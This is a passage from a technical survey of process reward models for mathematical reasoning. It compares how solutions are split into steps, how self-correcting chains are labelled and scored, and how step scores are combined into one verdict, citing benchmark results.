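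Steps can also be split by sentence, but a rule that cuts at every full stop would split "$2.25" in two, and one sentence can contain several deductions. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, but its models learned nothing useful from the process rewards with any of them. The team found it extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, so the result isn't evidence against any particular boundary.

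Splitting a response into steps by a fixed token budget works with any formatting but ignores the content, so a split can fall between "36 − 9 =" and its result. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by extending each step to the next line break. Its steps have about 350 tokens, and it raises the budget if a response would otherwise have more than 25 steps.

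### Cutting where the policy is unsure

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, cut where the policy was unsure what to write next. They measure confidence as the probability that the policy π gave to the token it actually wrote:

$$c_i = \pi(s_i \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is a single token, not a step. A step ends with each token whose confidence is below a threshold τ, and the last step ends where the solution ends.

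To set the threshold, the team samples 30 solutions to each problem, pools the confidence values of all their tokens, and chooses τ so that about 2% of tokens fall below it, an average of one cut per 50 tokens. Because the threshold is the same for all solutions, those that the policy writes confidently get fewer cuts. The team's reason for choosing 2% is weak. It cites a popular psychology book, Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, for the claim that 2% of human thinking is deep.

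Suppose the policy has written "36 − 9 =" and gives "27" a probability of 0.80, "25" 0.13 and "28" 0.07. With a threshold of 0.30, the step ends if the policy writes "25" but continues if it writes "27". The rule therefore tends to place a boundary right after an unlikely mistake, which is a good place for a label. But if the policy had given "25" a probability of 0.90, the step would continue past the mistake.

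Few of the resulting boundaries are where a reader would expect them. In solutions from a Mistral model, 2.7% were at line breaks and 4.6% at punctuation, so about 93% were inside sentences or formulas. Formulas made up 3.9% of the tokens but contained 21% of the boundaries, and 29% were at conjunctions. With a Llama model, 21.6% were at line breaks or punctuation, so the boundaries depend on the policy as well as the text.

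In Python programs, 80% of the cuts fell in comments. That is only slightly more than would be expected by length, since comments make up about 74% of the tokens in the paper's table. Liu and colleagues consider the result striking because they put the token share at only 19%, but the table gives about 20% as the share of lines. Most of the comments with cuts contain plans for the code that follows, which still fits the idea that the policy is least sure when it decides what to do next.

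### What AdaptiveStep achieved

Liu and colleagues labelled each step by applying the hard rule to eight continuations, which gave 388,000 training samples for mathematics. In best-of-64 selection on grade-school problems, their Llama-based PRM chose the right answer 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the entropy-regularised PRM, also built on Llama. With Mistral as the base, their PRM reached 85.8%, compared with 86.5% for the original *Math-Shepherd* model.

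AdaptiveStep also uses the PRM while the policy is generating text. The policy normally outputs its most likely token, but when that token's probability is below the threshold, the PRM scores several likely tokens and the policy outputs the highest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of problems the Mistral policy solved.

| Guidance | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 25.0 |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 75.7 | 27.6 |
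| Entropy-regularised PRM | 75.1 | 27.8 |
| AdaptiveStep PRM, Llama base | 79.5 | 28.6 |
| AdaptiveStep PRM, Mistral base | 77.3 | 26.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.4% on MATH is relative, from 25.0% to 28.6%. On GSM8K, the two older PRMs made the policy worse while both new ones improved it, possibly because the older ones had never learned to score a solution mid-sentence. On MATH, the older ones did better than the new Mistral-based PRM.

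The same kind of guidance raised the share of LeetCode problems solved from 26.3% to 28.0%, or three more problems out of 175. In best-of-N, the code PRM chose better than an ORM trained on the same data, but AdaptiveStep does not compare it with a PRM that treats each line as a step.

Liu and colleagues say that constructing their mathematics data took less than 70% of the resources needed for the two older PRMs' data. This saving can't be attributed to the step boundaries alone, because *Math-Shepherd* used several models and the entropy-regularised PRM used 16 continuations per step instead of eight. Using eight would halve the number of continuations, the largest part of the work, even if the number of steps stayed the same. The evidence is clearer for programs, where solutions averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.7 AdaptiveStep steps. At eight continuations per step, labelling those steps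 takes about 60% fewer continuations than labelling every line.

### Cuts at high-entropy tokens

A related rule uses the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The three probabilities above give an entropy of 0.63 after "36 − 9 =", whichever token the policy writes next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cuts where the entropy exceeds 1.0, so it makes no cut here even if the policy writes "25". Its cuts tend to fall at words such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so", where a solution can go in several directions.

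At each cut, the policy continues with each of its two most likely tokens, so the solutions form a tree. A fragment's label depends on how many of the solutions containing it are correct. After three rounds of branching, all eight solutions share the opening, but each fragment just before the last branching appears in only two, so the later labels are less certain.

Cao and colleagues retrained PRMs with the *Math-Shepherd* and OmegaPRM methods from the same base models, and their own PRM did better in most tests. But their method changes both how the policy samples solutions and where steps end, so the gain can't be attributed to the step boundaries. They used *ProcessBench* to test whether a PRM can tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether it can find the first error. On the MATH part, their 72-billion-parameter PRM was 88.4% accurate, compared with 87.8% for Qwen's PRM of the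 same size. They claim to have used only 1.5% as much training data as Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with their 1.42 million training examples.

Lowering the entropy threshold from 2.4 to 0.8 also raised accuracy on MATH from 49.4% to 58.1%. But it increased the text generated per problem from 1,880 to 3,047 tokens, so this result reflects the amount of search rather than the best size for a scored step.

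Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, start with the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy but keep only words that signal a transition, such as "however" or "first". They then move each cut to the end of a sentence. Unlike AdaptiveStep, this method avoids breaking formulas, but it cannot score a number as soon as it appears. Reinforcement learning with these steps reached an average accuracy of 51.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for GRPO, but the method also changed the reward and the order of training problems.

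### Training on several step sizes

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, use steps of more than one size in training. They merge neighbouring steps into larger ones, give each merged step the label of the last original step in it, and train on the merged steps before the single ones. For the pens solution, merging in pairs gives the two blocks in the first table. At test time, the PRM still scores single steps.

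Hu and colleagues merged PRM800K steps in pairs and added the merged steps to the original data. This improved average best-of-N accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points in all twelve comparisons, across two base models, two test sets and three losses. The best number of steps to merge depended on the loss, and with PQM's ranking loss, merging four lowered accuracy on MATH. The merged steps also gave the PRM more training examples, so repeating the original examples to match that number would have been a useful control.

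*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the PRM on pairs of steps as well as single steps, and a pair can count as correct if its second step repairs the first. When this PRM chose each next step from 16 candidates, the policy reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for a PRM trained only on single steps. The method changes the labels and the amount of data along with the step size. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test of only 90 problems. With automatic labels and up to 512 candidates, the same policy reached 72.2% with the PRM trained on pairs and 70.0% with the single-step PRM, a difference of about two problems.

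At the other extreme, a PRM can score every token. If each label takes eight continuations, labelling every token of a 200-token solution would take 1,600, compared with 32 for labelling four lines. IPVRM avoids this sampling, but its rewards for single tokens hardly predicted success.

### Tests that change only the boundary

AdaptiveStep includes one such test, which changes where a PRM scores a solution but not how the PRM was trained. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual scoring points with five random positions and repeated the best-of-64 test.

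| PRM | Usual positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama base | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral base | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Entropy-regularised PRM | 88.7 | 87.7 |

The differences are small, and one of the PRMs did better with random positions. Careful placement of step boundaries therefore seems to matter little for choosing among finished solutions, at least on easy problems. The test doesn't show whether the boundaries matter in training or for locating errors.

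*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in reinforcement learning. It used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score up to six segments of each response and gave every token in a segment the same process reward. If one segment contained both "The discount is 9" and "36 − 9 = 25", a low score would penalize the correct statement along with the wrong subtraction. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 64.4% on MATH with cuts at the five highest entropy peaks, 29.8% with segments of equal length, and 2.4% with random cuts. The same policy reached 61.2% when trained on outcomes alone.

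Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to segments that mix correct and incorrect text. But long segments between entropy peaks can mix them too. A score of 2.4% means training collapsed, so the figures don't measure how good each division is. Accuracy also fell to nearly zero in another run with entropy cuts when the team changed only how they normalized the PRM's scores. The comparison omits line breaks, the most obvious alternative.

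Li and colleagues varied the length of the steps rather than their position. Their method rewards steps that make the known answer more likely and penalizes the least useful steps of overlong responses. Accuracy on MATH was 83.6% with 150-token steps and 86.5% with 350-token steps. With 650-token steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 33.9% to 29.0%, and responses became more than 50% longer. A medium size therefore worked best for this method, but the team chose 350 tokens using the same benchmarks as for its main results. The reward also doesn't come from a trained PRM.

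None of these studies establishes a best step size for PRMs. StepWiser's self-marked chunks gave mixed results and came from a retrained policy. A direct test would train PRMs on the same solutions with the same labelling budget, vary only where the solutions are split into steps, and measure how well each PRM finds errors. It would have to record each error's position in the text, because "step 3" refers to different text under each split.

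## Verifying long chains that correct themselves

Where a step should end is even less clear in the long traces of reasoning models, which contain guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections. In such a *reflective chain*, a wrong step doesn't make everything after it wrong. Suppose the policy notices its mistake in the pens problem and writes:

1. 12 × 3 = 36.
2. The discount is 9.
3. 36 − 9 = 25.
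4. Wait, 36 − 9 is 27.
5. The answer is 27.

The table shows what three kinds of PRM should output for a policy that recovers from the error in step 3 60% of the time. The values are invented.

| Step | First-error model | Value model | State-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The discount is 9 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wait, 36 − 9 is 27 | 0 or untrained | 0.99 | 1 |
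| The answer is 27 | 0 or untrained | 1.00 | 1 |

A first-error model finds the mistake, but all steps after the first error were either labeled wrong or left out of its training data, so it cannot show that the chain ends with a sound argument.

A value model recovers after the correction, but it shows the mistake less clearly as the policy gets better at correcting itself.

A *state-based* model scores only the claims that have not been withdrawn so far. Its score falls at step 3 and returns to 1 when 27 replaces 25. Taking the product or minimum of these scores would still reject the chain, so the score after the last step is a better score for the whole chain.

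*Beyond the First Error* tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that reached the right answer. Solutions in the first set had no errors, and those in the second had errors that they later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. A PRM from Skywork accepted 93% and 59%, and the original *Math-Shepherd* model accepted 79% and 27%. Neither set contained a solution with a wrong answer, so a PRM that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

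### How often chains correct themselves

Corrections seem to be rare once a chain has reached an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. A language model located every candidate answer in each solution, and a program compared each answer with the next. In over 90% of cases, the text between two candidate answers only confirmed the earlier one. It replaced a wrong answer with a right one in less than 2% of cases for most models. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

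The correction in the pens chain would count here, because 25 is a candidate for the price. If the policy had written "12 × 3 = 35" and fixed it on the next line, the method would have missed the correction, because 35 is not a candidate answer. So these figures may undercount corrections in the middle of a derivation.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 whole chains with human labels, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. About 67.8% of the reflections in these chains didn't help to reach the right answer. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because the team mainly sent annotators chains that were likely to contain errors.

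A verifier therefore can't treat "wait" as a sign that the policy has corrected a mistake. After step 3, the policy might instead write "Wait, let me check: 36 − 9 = 25. Yes." A PRM should give that line a low score.

### Labels for errors that spread and errors that stop

*Beyond the First Error* keeps labelling after the first mistake, using two rules:

- *Error propagation*: a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach.
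- *Error cessation*: a step after an error is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error.

The five steps of the pens chain get the labels 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. In the original solution, which never corrects the 25, "The answer is 25" gets a 0. The rules thus settle a case that earlier methods left open, but they don't settle every case. A line that contains only "Let me check that subtraction" neither builds on the error nor corrects it, so the judge has to decide how to label it.

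The judge was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with both rules in its prompt. It labelled solutions to problems from the MATH training set and past AIME competitions, which gave 1.7 million training samples. When people checked a sample of judgments, they accepted 96.3% of o1's, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. They accepted a judgment only if both the label and the explanation were reasonable. Seeing the explanation while deciding may have made them more likely to agree.

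Training uses ordinary cross-entropy summed over every step, whereas first-error training stops at the first error. The pens chain therefore gives five labels instead of three.

The table compares the resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM with others. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the team had fine-tuned to write long chains. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts.

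| PRM | Best-of-64, MATH | Best-of-64, AIME 2024 | Step precision | Step recall | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 71.2 | 13.3 | 64.0 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Trained on *Math-Shepherd* data | 75.8 | 23.3 | 61.3 | 99.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6 | 16.7 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 76.8 |
| Original *Math-Shepherd* model | 77.8 | 26.7 | 86.3 | 37.6 | 52.3 |
| Propagation and cessation labels | 81.6 | 26.7 | 85.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

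The first three PRMs accept nearly every correct step, but more than a third of the steps they accept are wrong. A PRM that accepted every step might match their F1 scores of about 76%, because the figures are consistent with up to 62% of the test steps being correct, and at 62% it would also score 76%. The Qwen PRM may therefore accept self-corrected solutions partly because it is lenient in general.

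The new PRM is the most balanced of the five, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, o1 helped label both the training data and the test steps. Second, the team scored every solution in best-of-64 by its last step. This disadvantages PRMs whose labels stop at the first error, because they have had little training on later steps.

A control experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from having more labels. The team trained a second PRM on the same solutions but removed all labels after the first error, which lowered best-of-64 accuracy on MATH from 79.2% to 78.0%. When they added more solutions to make up for the missing labels, accuracy returned to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the PRM trained on the full labels still led, but only by one or two problems out of 30.

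The labels also outperformed Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions, scoring 78.6% against 76.0% in best-of-64 on MATH. Monte Carlo labelling took about 23,000 GPU hours, and it is poorly suited to reflective chains because the completer often corrects mistakes in the step it is supposed to test. Two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps and agreed less on chains with more steps.

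### Judging only the claims that still stand

Under error cessation, a step that takes a sound new approach gets a label of 1 even if the chain has not withdrawn the old result. If "Each pen costs $2.25" followed step 3, it would count as correct even though the chain had not withdrawn the 25. An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes instead judging the whole set of claims that have not been withdrawn.

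The proposal represents a chain as a graph whose nodes are premises, intermediate results and the final answer. An arrow from one node to another means the second follows from the first. The graph is faulty if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it. Adding nodes can't remove an error, but a correction can, by deleting the faulty node and everything that depended on it.

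In the pens chain, the graph contains 36, 9 and 25 after step 3, and 36, 9 and 27 after step 4. A program would write out the second graph as "12 × 3 = 36. The discount is 9. 36 − 9 = 27." and give this text to an ordinary step classifier. If the error probability fell from 0.95 to 0.04, step 4 would get credit for the drop of 0.91.

The idea is still conceptual. The paper's classifier was trained on chains without corrections, and no experiment applies it to reflective ones. Using it this way would also require building the graph, which means deciding exactly which claims to remove after a "wait". That is hard when a chain drops an approach without comment. Each deletion would also change the earlier text, so the classifier would have to process it again.

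*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* comes closest to a trained version, because it estimates the probability that a step repairs a faulty solution. Suppose the pens chain has a 0.05 probability of being valid after step 3. If step 4 has a 0.9 probability of repairing a fault and a 0.02 probability of causing one, the probability that the chain is valid rises to 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.90. But the method's human labels come from PRM800K, where labelling normally stops at the first error, so the model has to learn to recognise repairs mainly from final answers.

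Whether abandoned branches should count depends on what the score is for. Someone checking whether the final argument is sound can ignore them, because withdrawn claims are not part of it. The choice is harder in reinforcement learning, because ignoring abandoned errors gives the policy no reason to avoid them, while penalizing them permanently rewards hiding a mistake more than correcting it. A possible compromise is to reward the change in the state's score, so that the penalty for an error and the credit for repairing it cancel out, and the policy can't gain by making mistakes and then repairing them.

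Correct branches can also be wasteful, which a single correctness score can't show. He et al. had annotators label usefulness separately from correctness and found that about 27% of the reasoning was redundant.

### Scoring the trace with its final response

Many reasoning models follow a long trace with a short, orderly final response. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to score both parts of the output from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model. The scores separated the two models more clearly on their final responses than on their traces.

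Their own PRM takes the final response as an input when it scores each step of the trace. The training target for a step combines three numbers. The first is the similarity between the step and the step at the same position in the response. The second is a rating from a strong language model such as GPT-4o. The third measures coherence, by comparing the step's similarity to the previous step with that of steps from unrelated traces. A softmax sets the weights, so the highest number counts most:

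$$r_t = \sum_k \frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^j}}\; r_t^k$$

The whole trace also gets a target. The strong model summarizes the trace's strategy as a template, a policy attempts the problem several times following that template, and the share of correct answers becomes the target. The loss is the squared error on both kinds of target.

This design could easily overlook a corrected mistake. The text "36 − 9 = 25" closely resembles "36 − 9 = 27" in the response, so the similarity might be 0.9. With a coherence of 0.5 and a rating of only 0.1, the target is 0.60. A correct step with a rating of 0.9 would get 0.80, which is not much higher. The similarity measure also assumes that the trace and the response have the same number of steps, so a single withdrawn step in the trace misaligns every later pair.

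ReasonFlux-PRM was nevertheless good at choosing training data. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 traces selected from 59,000. The model scored 84.8% on MATH when their 7-billion-parameter PRM chose the traces, 78.8% when people chose them and 77.0% when Qwen's larger PRM did. In reinforcement learning, a smaller Qwen model reached 77.2% with rewards from ReasonFlux-PRM, 74.8% with rewards from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 73.6% with rewards based only on checking answers. None of these tests measures whether ReasonFlux-PRM can find an error in a trace.

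### Splitting tentative text

Reflective text contains many lines that make no definite claim, such as "Maybe the discount applies only to the first pen". Marking this line wrong would penalize exploration, and marking it correct would reward a guess. PRM800K's neutral label would suit it better.

A step can also contain both a mistake and its correction. If steps 3 and 4 of the pens chain form one step, a state-based model should accept it, because the mistake has been corrected to 27 by the end. DeltaBench's annotators mark whether a section contains any error, so they would mark the same text as faulty.

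Both teams that labelled long chains used a language model to divide them. *Beyond the First Error* replaced all line breaks with spaces, had the language model divide the text again by meaning, and fine-tuned the policy on about 2,000 of these chains so that it would mark its own steps. He et al. split the chains at double line breaks, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections that each cover one subtask. Their chains average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections.

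Simpler rules for splitting chains into steps may be enough for choosing among finished chains. *Beyond the First Error* tested this on AIME 2024 with chains from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using ten candidates per problem, at most two of them correct. Its PRM chose a correct chain for 53.3% of the problems when a program split the chains at words that signal reflection, and for 50.0% when it split them at double line breaks. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the figures were 36.7% and 33.3%. The two rules differ by a single problem for each PRM.

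### Finding errors in long traces

On DeltaBench, a verifier must find every faulty section, including those after the first error. The score is the usual F1 of precision and recall, averaged over the chains. The last column of the table shows how often the section a PRM scored lowest was faulty.

| Verifier | Type | F1 | Lowest-scoring section is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | prompted judge | 40.8 | – |
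| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | step classifier | 29.2 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted judge | 28.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step classifier | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| o1-mini | prompted judge | 19.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B PRM, DeepSeek data | step classifier | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | step classifier | 3.1 | 31.9 |

o1-mini scored 87.9% on *ProcessBench* but only 19.9% here, so success at finding the first error in a short solution doesn't carry over to finding all errors in a long one. The chains and verifiers date from early 2025 or before, however, so the table is a poor guide to what current judges can do.

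The PRMs' F1 scores also depend on an unusual cut-off. He and colleagues flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average over the dataset. This cut-off probably explains the Skywork model's very low F1, because the section Skywork scored lowest was faulty in nearly a third of chains. That is far more often than for the Llama-based PRM, even though the Llama-based PRM has a much higher F1.

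The prompted judges did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on shorter ones. The PRMs' accuracy varied less with length but was lower overall. Most verifiers were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy.

### A small scorer on the policy's hidden states

A verifier can avoid the question of which steps count by predicting only whether the chain will succeed. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, did this without a separate language model. At each double line break, they took the hidden state that the policy had already computed and passed it through a network with two layers:

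$$r_t = \sigma\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training changes only the matrices W and biases b. For each policy, the team used 5,000 chains with right answers and 5,000 with wrong ones, all on older problems from HMMT, an American mathematics competition. They gave every step the label of its chain's final answer. In the corrected pens chain, even the mistaken step "36 − 9 = 25" would get a 1, so the scorer learns to estimate value and can't be expected to locate errors.

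To choose an answer, Liang and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by its average step score. The table compares this method with plain voting and with voting weighted by scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. All three methods use the same 64 chains per problem.

| Policy | Test | Majority voting | Qwen PRM weights | Hidden-state weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
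| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | HMMT 2025 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 68.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 67.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

The small scorer beat the PRM in all six comparisons, by up to 4.2 points, or five more correct answers out of 120 (30 problems, each run four times). The scorer had the advantage of training on the same policy's chains and on earlier problems from the same competition, while the PRM had trained on much shorter solutions by other models. Training a PRM on the same 10,000 chains would show whether the hidden states hold better information than the text.

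The scorer adds less than a millionth to the computation needed to generate a step, but it needs access to the policy's hidden states and must be retrained for every policy. Its scores are available before a chain is finished, so Liang and colleagues stop the lowest-scoring chain whenever the GPU's memory is full. This reduced the time per problem by 45% to 70% on average compared with plain voting. It could cut off a chain right after "36 − 9 = 25", before the correction, although averaging the scores of all steps so far makes it less likely that one low score causes a chain to be stopped.

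## Combining step scores into one verdict

The rule for combining step scores can change which solution a verifier picks, even when the scores stay the same. Liang and colleagues averaged the step scores of each chain, while the PRM trained on propagation and cessation labels used only the last step's score.

### Five common rules

Suppose a PRM scores two solutions to the same problem. The sound one has ten steps at 0.95 each, and the faulty one has three steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9.

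| Rule | Formula | Sound solution | Faulty solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>T</sub> | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | lowest r<sub>t</sub> | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | (r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>T</sub>)<sup>1/T</sup> | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Average | (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>)/T | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Last step | r<sub>T</sub> | 0.95 | 0.90 |

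Only the product prefers the faulty solution.

The product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, provided that each score is conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

Taking the minimum gives a solution the score of its weakest step. A solution can't be more likely to be correct than its most doubtful step, so the minimum is an upper limit on the product of the step scores. It ignores how many steps are doubtful. A solution whose lowest step score is 0.8 gets 0.8 whether one step has that score or ten do.

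The geometric mean and the average measure the typical quality of a step, so length alone doesn't change them. However, they dilute errors. If nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.73 and the average is 0.89. A solution with ten steps at 0.70 has no obvious error, but it scores only 0.70 on both measures.

The last-step rule assumes that the final score already takes the earlier steps into account.

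### How multiplication penalizes length

Multiplying the step scores favors shorter solutions, which can be appropriate. If one in twenty steps with a score of 0.95 is wrong, a solution with ten such steps has a 40% chance of containing an error, so a long solution should score lower.

The preference becomes a bias when the PRM scores sound steps too low. If steps scored at 0.95 are correct 99% of the time, the ten-step solution has a 90% chance of being free of errors, but the product of its scores is still 0.60 because the small underestimate compounds with every step. In this example, a sound solution of eight steps would beat the faulty one, but a sound solution of nine steps would lose to it.

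Taking the geometric mean removes this penalty. When all candidates have the same number of steps, the product and the geometric mean rank them identically.

### Why values need only the last score

Multiplying step scores is a mistake when the scores are values. Suppose a sound solution to a hard problem has values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95 after its four steps, and a faulty two-step solution has values of 0.10 and 0.30. The products are 0.017 and 0.030, so the faulty solution ranks higher. The minimum is 0.10 for both. Of these three methods, only using the last score, 0.95 versus 0.30, ranks the sound solution higher.

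The earlier values are older forecasts of the same event. Multiplying them is like multiplying Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of the chance of rain on Saturday. The same applies to a PRM trained to predict whether all steps so far are correct, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues. If its scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the last score is already the estimate for the whole solution, and multiplying all three would lower it to 0.73.

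Zhang and colleagues make this argument for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and report that using the last step's score worked better for several of these models. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, they recommend the product or the minimum. The table gives average best-of-8 accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The RLHFlow models are two open PRMs trained the same way as *Math-Shepherd*.

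| PRM | Labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original *Math-Shepherd* model | Monte Carlo | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Monte Carlo | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Monte Carlo | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen, *Math-Shepherd* data | Monte Carlo | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | filtered | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
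| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | filtered | 69.3 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

The last three rows fit the argument, because their labels are closest to correctness and the last step's score did worst for each. The Monte Carlo PRMs provide weaker evidence, because the last step's score beat the product of all the step scores for only one of the four, and for none when a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions.

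MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions, accounts for much of the gap between the product and the last score. On this benchmark, the first RLHFlow model chose the right answer from the larger policy's solutions 83.4% of the time with the product and 67.1% with the last score. Without MMLU STEM, the last score beats the product in six of the eight comparisons, although two of those leads are below 0.1 points. The final line of a multiple-choice solution may contain little more than the letter of an option, which a PRM trained on numerical answers may score poorly.

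An older experiment gives stronger support for treating Monte Carlo scores differently. In the 2024 MiPS study, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers on soft labels and compared ten rules for combining step scores. The product and the minimum did worse than an ORM. The highest step score, the sum of the logits log(r/(1 − r)) and the average of the odds r/(1 − r) did much better. With the highest score, the verifier beat the ORM by 4.16 points on MATH.

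A wrong solution can start well, so judging a solution by its best step seems odd. On the pens problem, the highest value was 0.98, just before the error, and a right solution would end at 1.00. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule still works because their verifier was less confident about early steps, where the labels are noisier. The highest score then tends to come late in the solution, so the rule behaves much like the last-step rule. Leaving out the early scores sometimes improved their results.

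Summing the logits favors longer solutions, the opposite of the product's bias. Every step that scores above 0.5 raises the sum, so the ten-step solution gets 29.4 and the three-step one gets 5.8. A policy could increase its score by adding obvious steps.

The best rule also depended on whether the labels were hard or soft. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for verifiers trained from three 7-billion-parameter models.

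| Labels and rule | Llemma | MetaMath-Llemma | MetaMath-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, highest score | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, lowest score | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard, highest score | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard, lowest score | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

A hard label is closer to a judgement of correctness, so it makes sense that the lowest score suits it better. Wang and colleagues also found that rules that did well on the labelled training solutions generally did well in the test, so developers can choose a rule by trying several on the training solutions, without using the test problems.

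Using only the last score treats the PRM as an ORM, which Zhang and colleagues say departs from the PRM's original purpose. Step labels may still help in training, since in the MiPS study the last score of a verifier trained on them was sometimes a much better guide than an ORM's score.

### Deleting one step

If multiplication favours short solutions, leaving out part of an argument might raise its score. Zheng (2026) tested this in *StrictPRMBench* with seven scoring models on problems from GSM8K and MATH, using 32 solutions per problem by QwQ-32B-Preview. Zheng copied one solution, removed a step the argument needs while keeping the final answer, and replaced another candidate with the edited copy. The scoring model then scored the copy afresh, and Zheng checked whether the aggregation rule now picked a different solution.

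If the other scores stayed the same, deleting step k would change the logarithms of the product P and the geometric mean G by

$$\Delta \log P = -\log r_k, \qquad \Delta \log G = \frac{\log G - \log r_k}{T-1}$$

Deleting a step raises the product whenever that step scored below 1, but raises the geometric mean only if the step scored below the mean. Deleting the 0.8 step from the faulty solution would raise the product from 0.65 to 0.81, the geometric mean from 0.87 to 0.90, and the minimum from 0.80 to 0.90. The minimum would rise because no other step scored as low as 0.8. In practice, the PRM may give the later steps lower scores because of the gap, and the edited solution still has to outscore the other candidates.

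Zheng compared the product with the geometric mean across 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark. The product changed its selection more often in all 14, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. It also changed its selection more often than the minimum, by 10.1 points, and the last-step rule, by 12.7 points.

The size of the effect varied greatly. For a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model on GSM8K, the selected answer changed on 32.6% of problems with the product and 5.9% with the geometric mean. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the figures were 4.0% and 3.2% on GSM8K, and 8.2% and 6.9% on MATH. Eleven of the 14 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but neither Qwen difference was. The large average is therefore weak evidence about the better PRMs.

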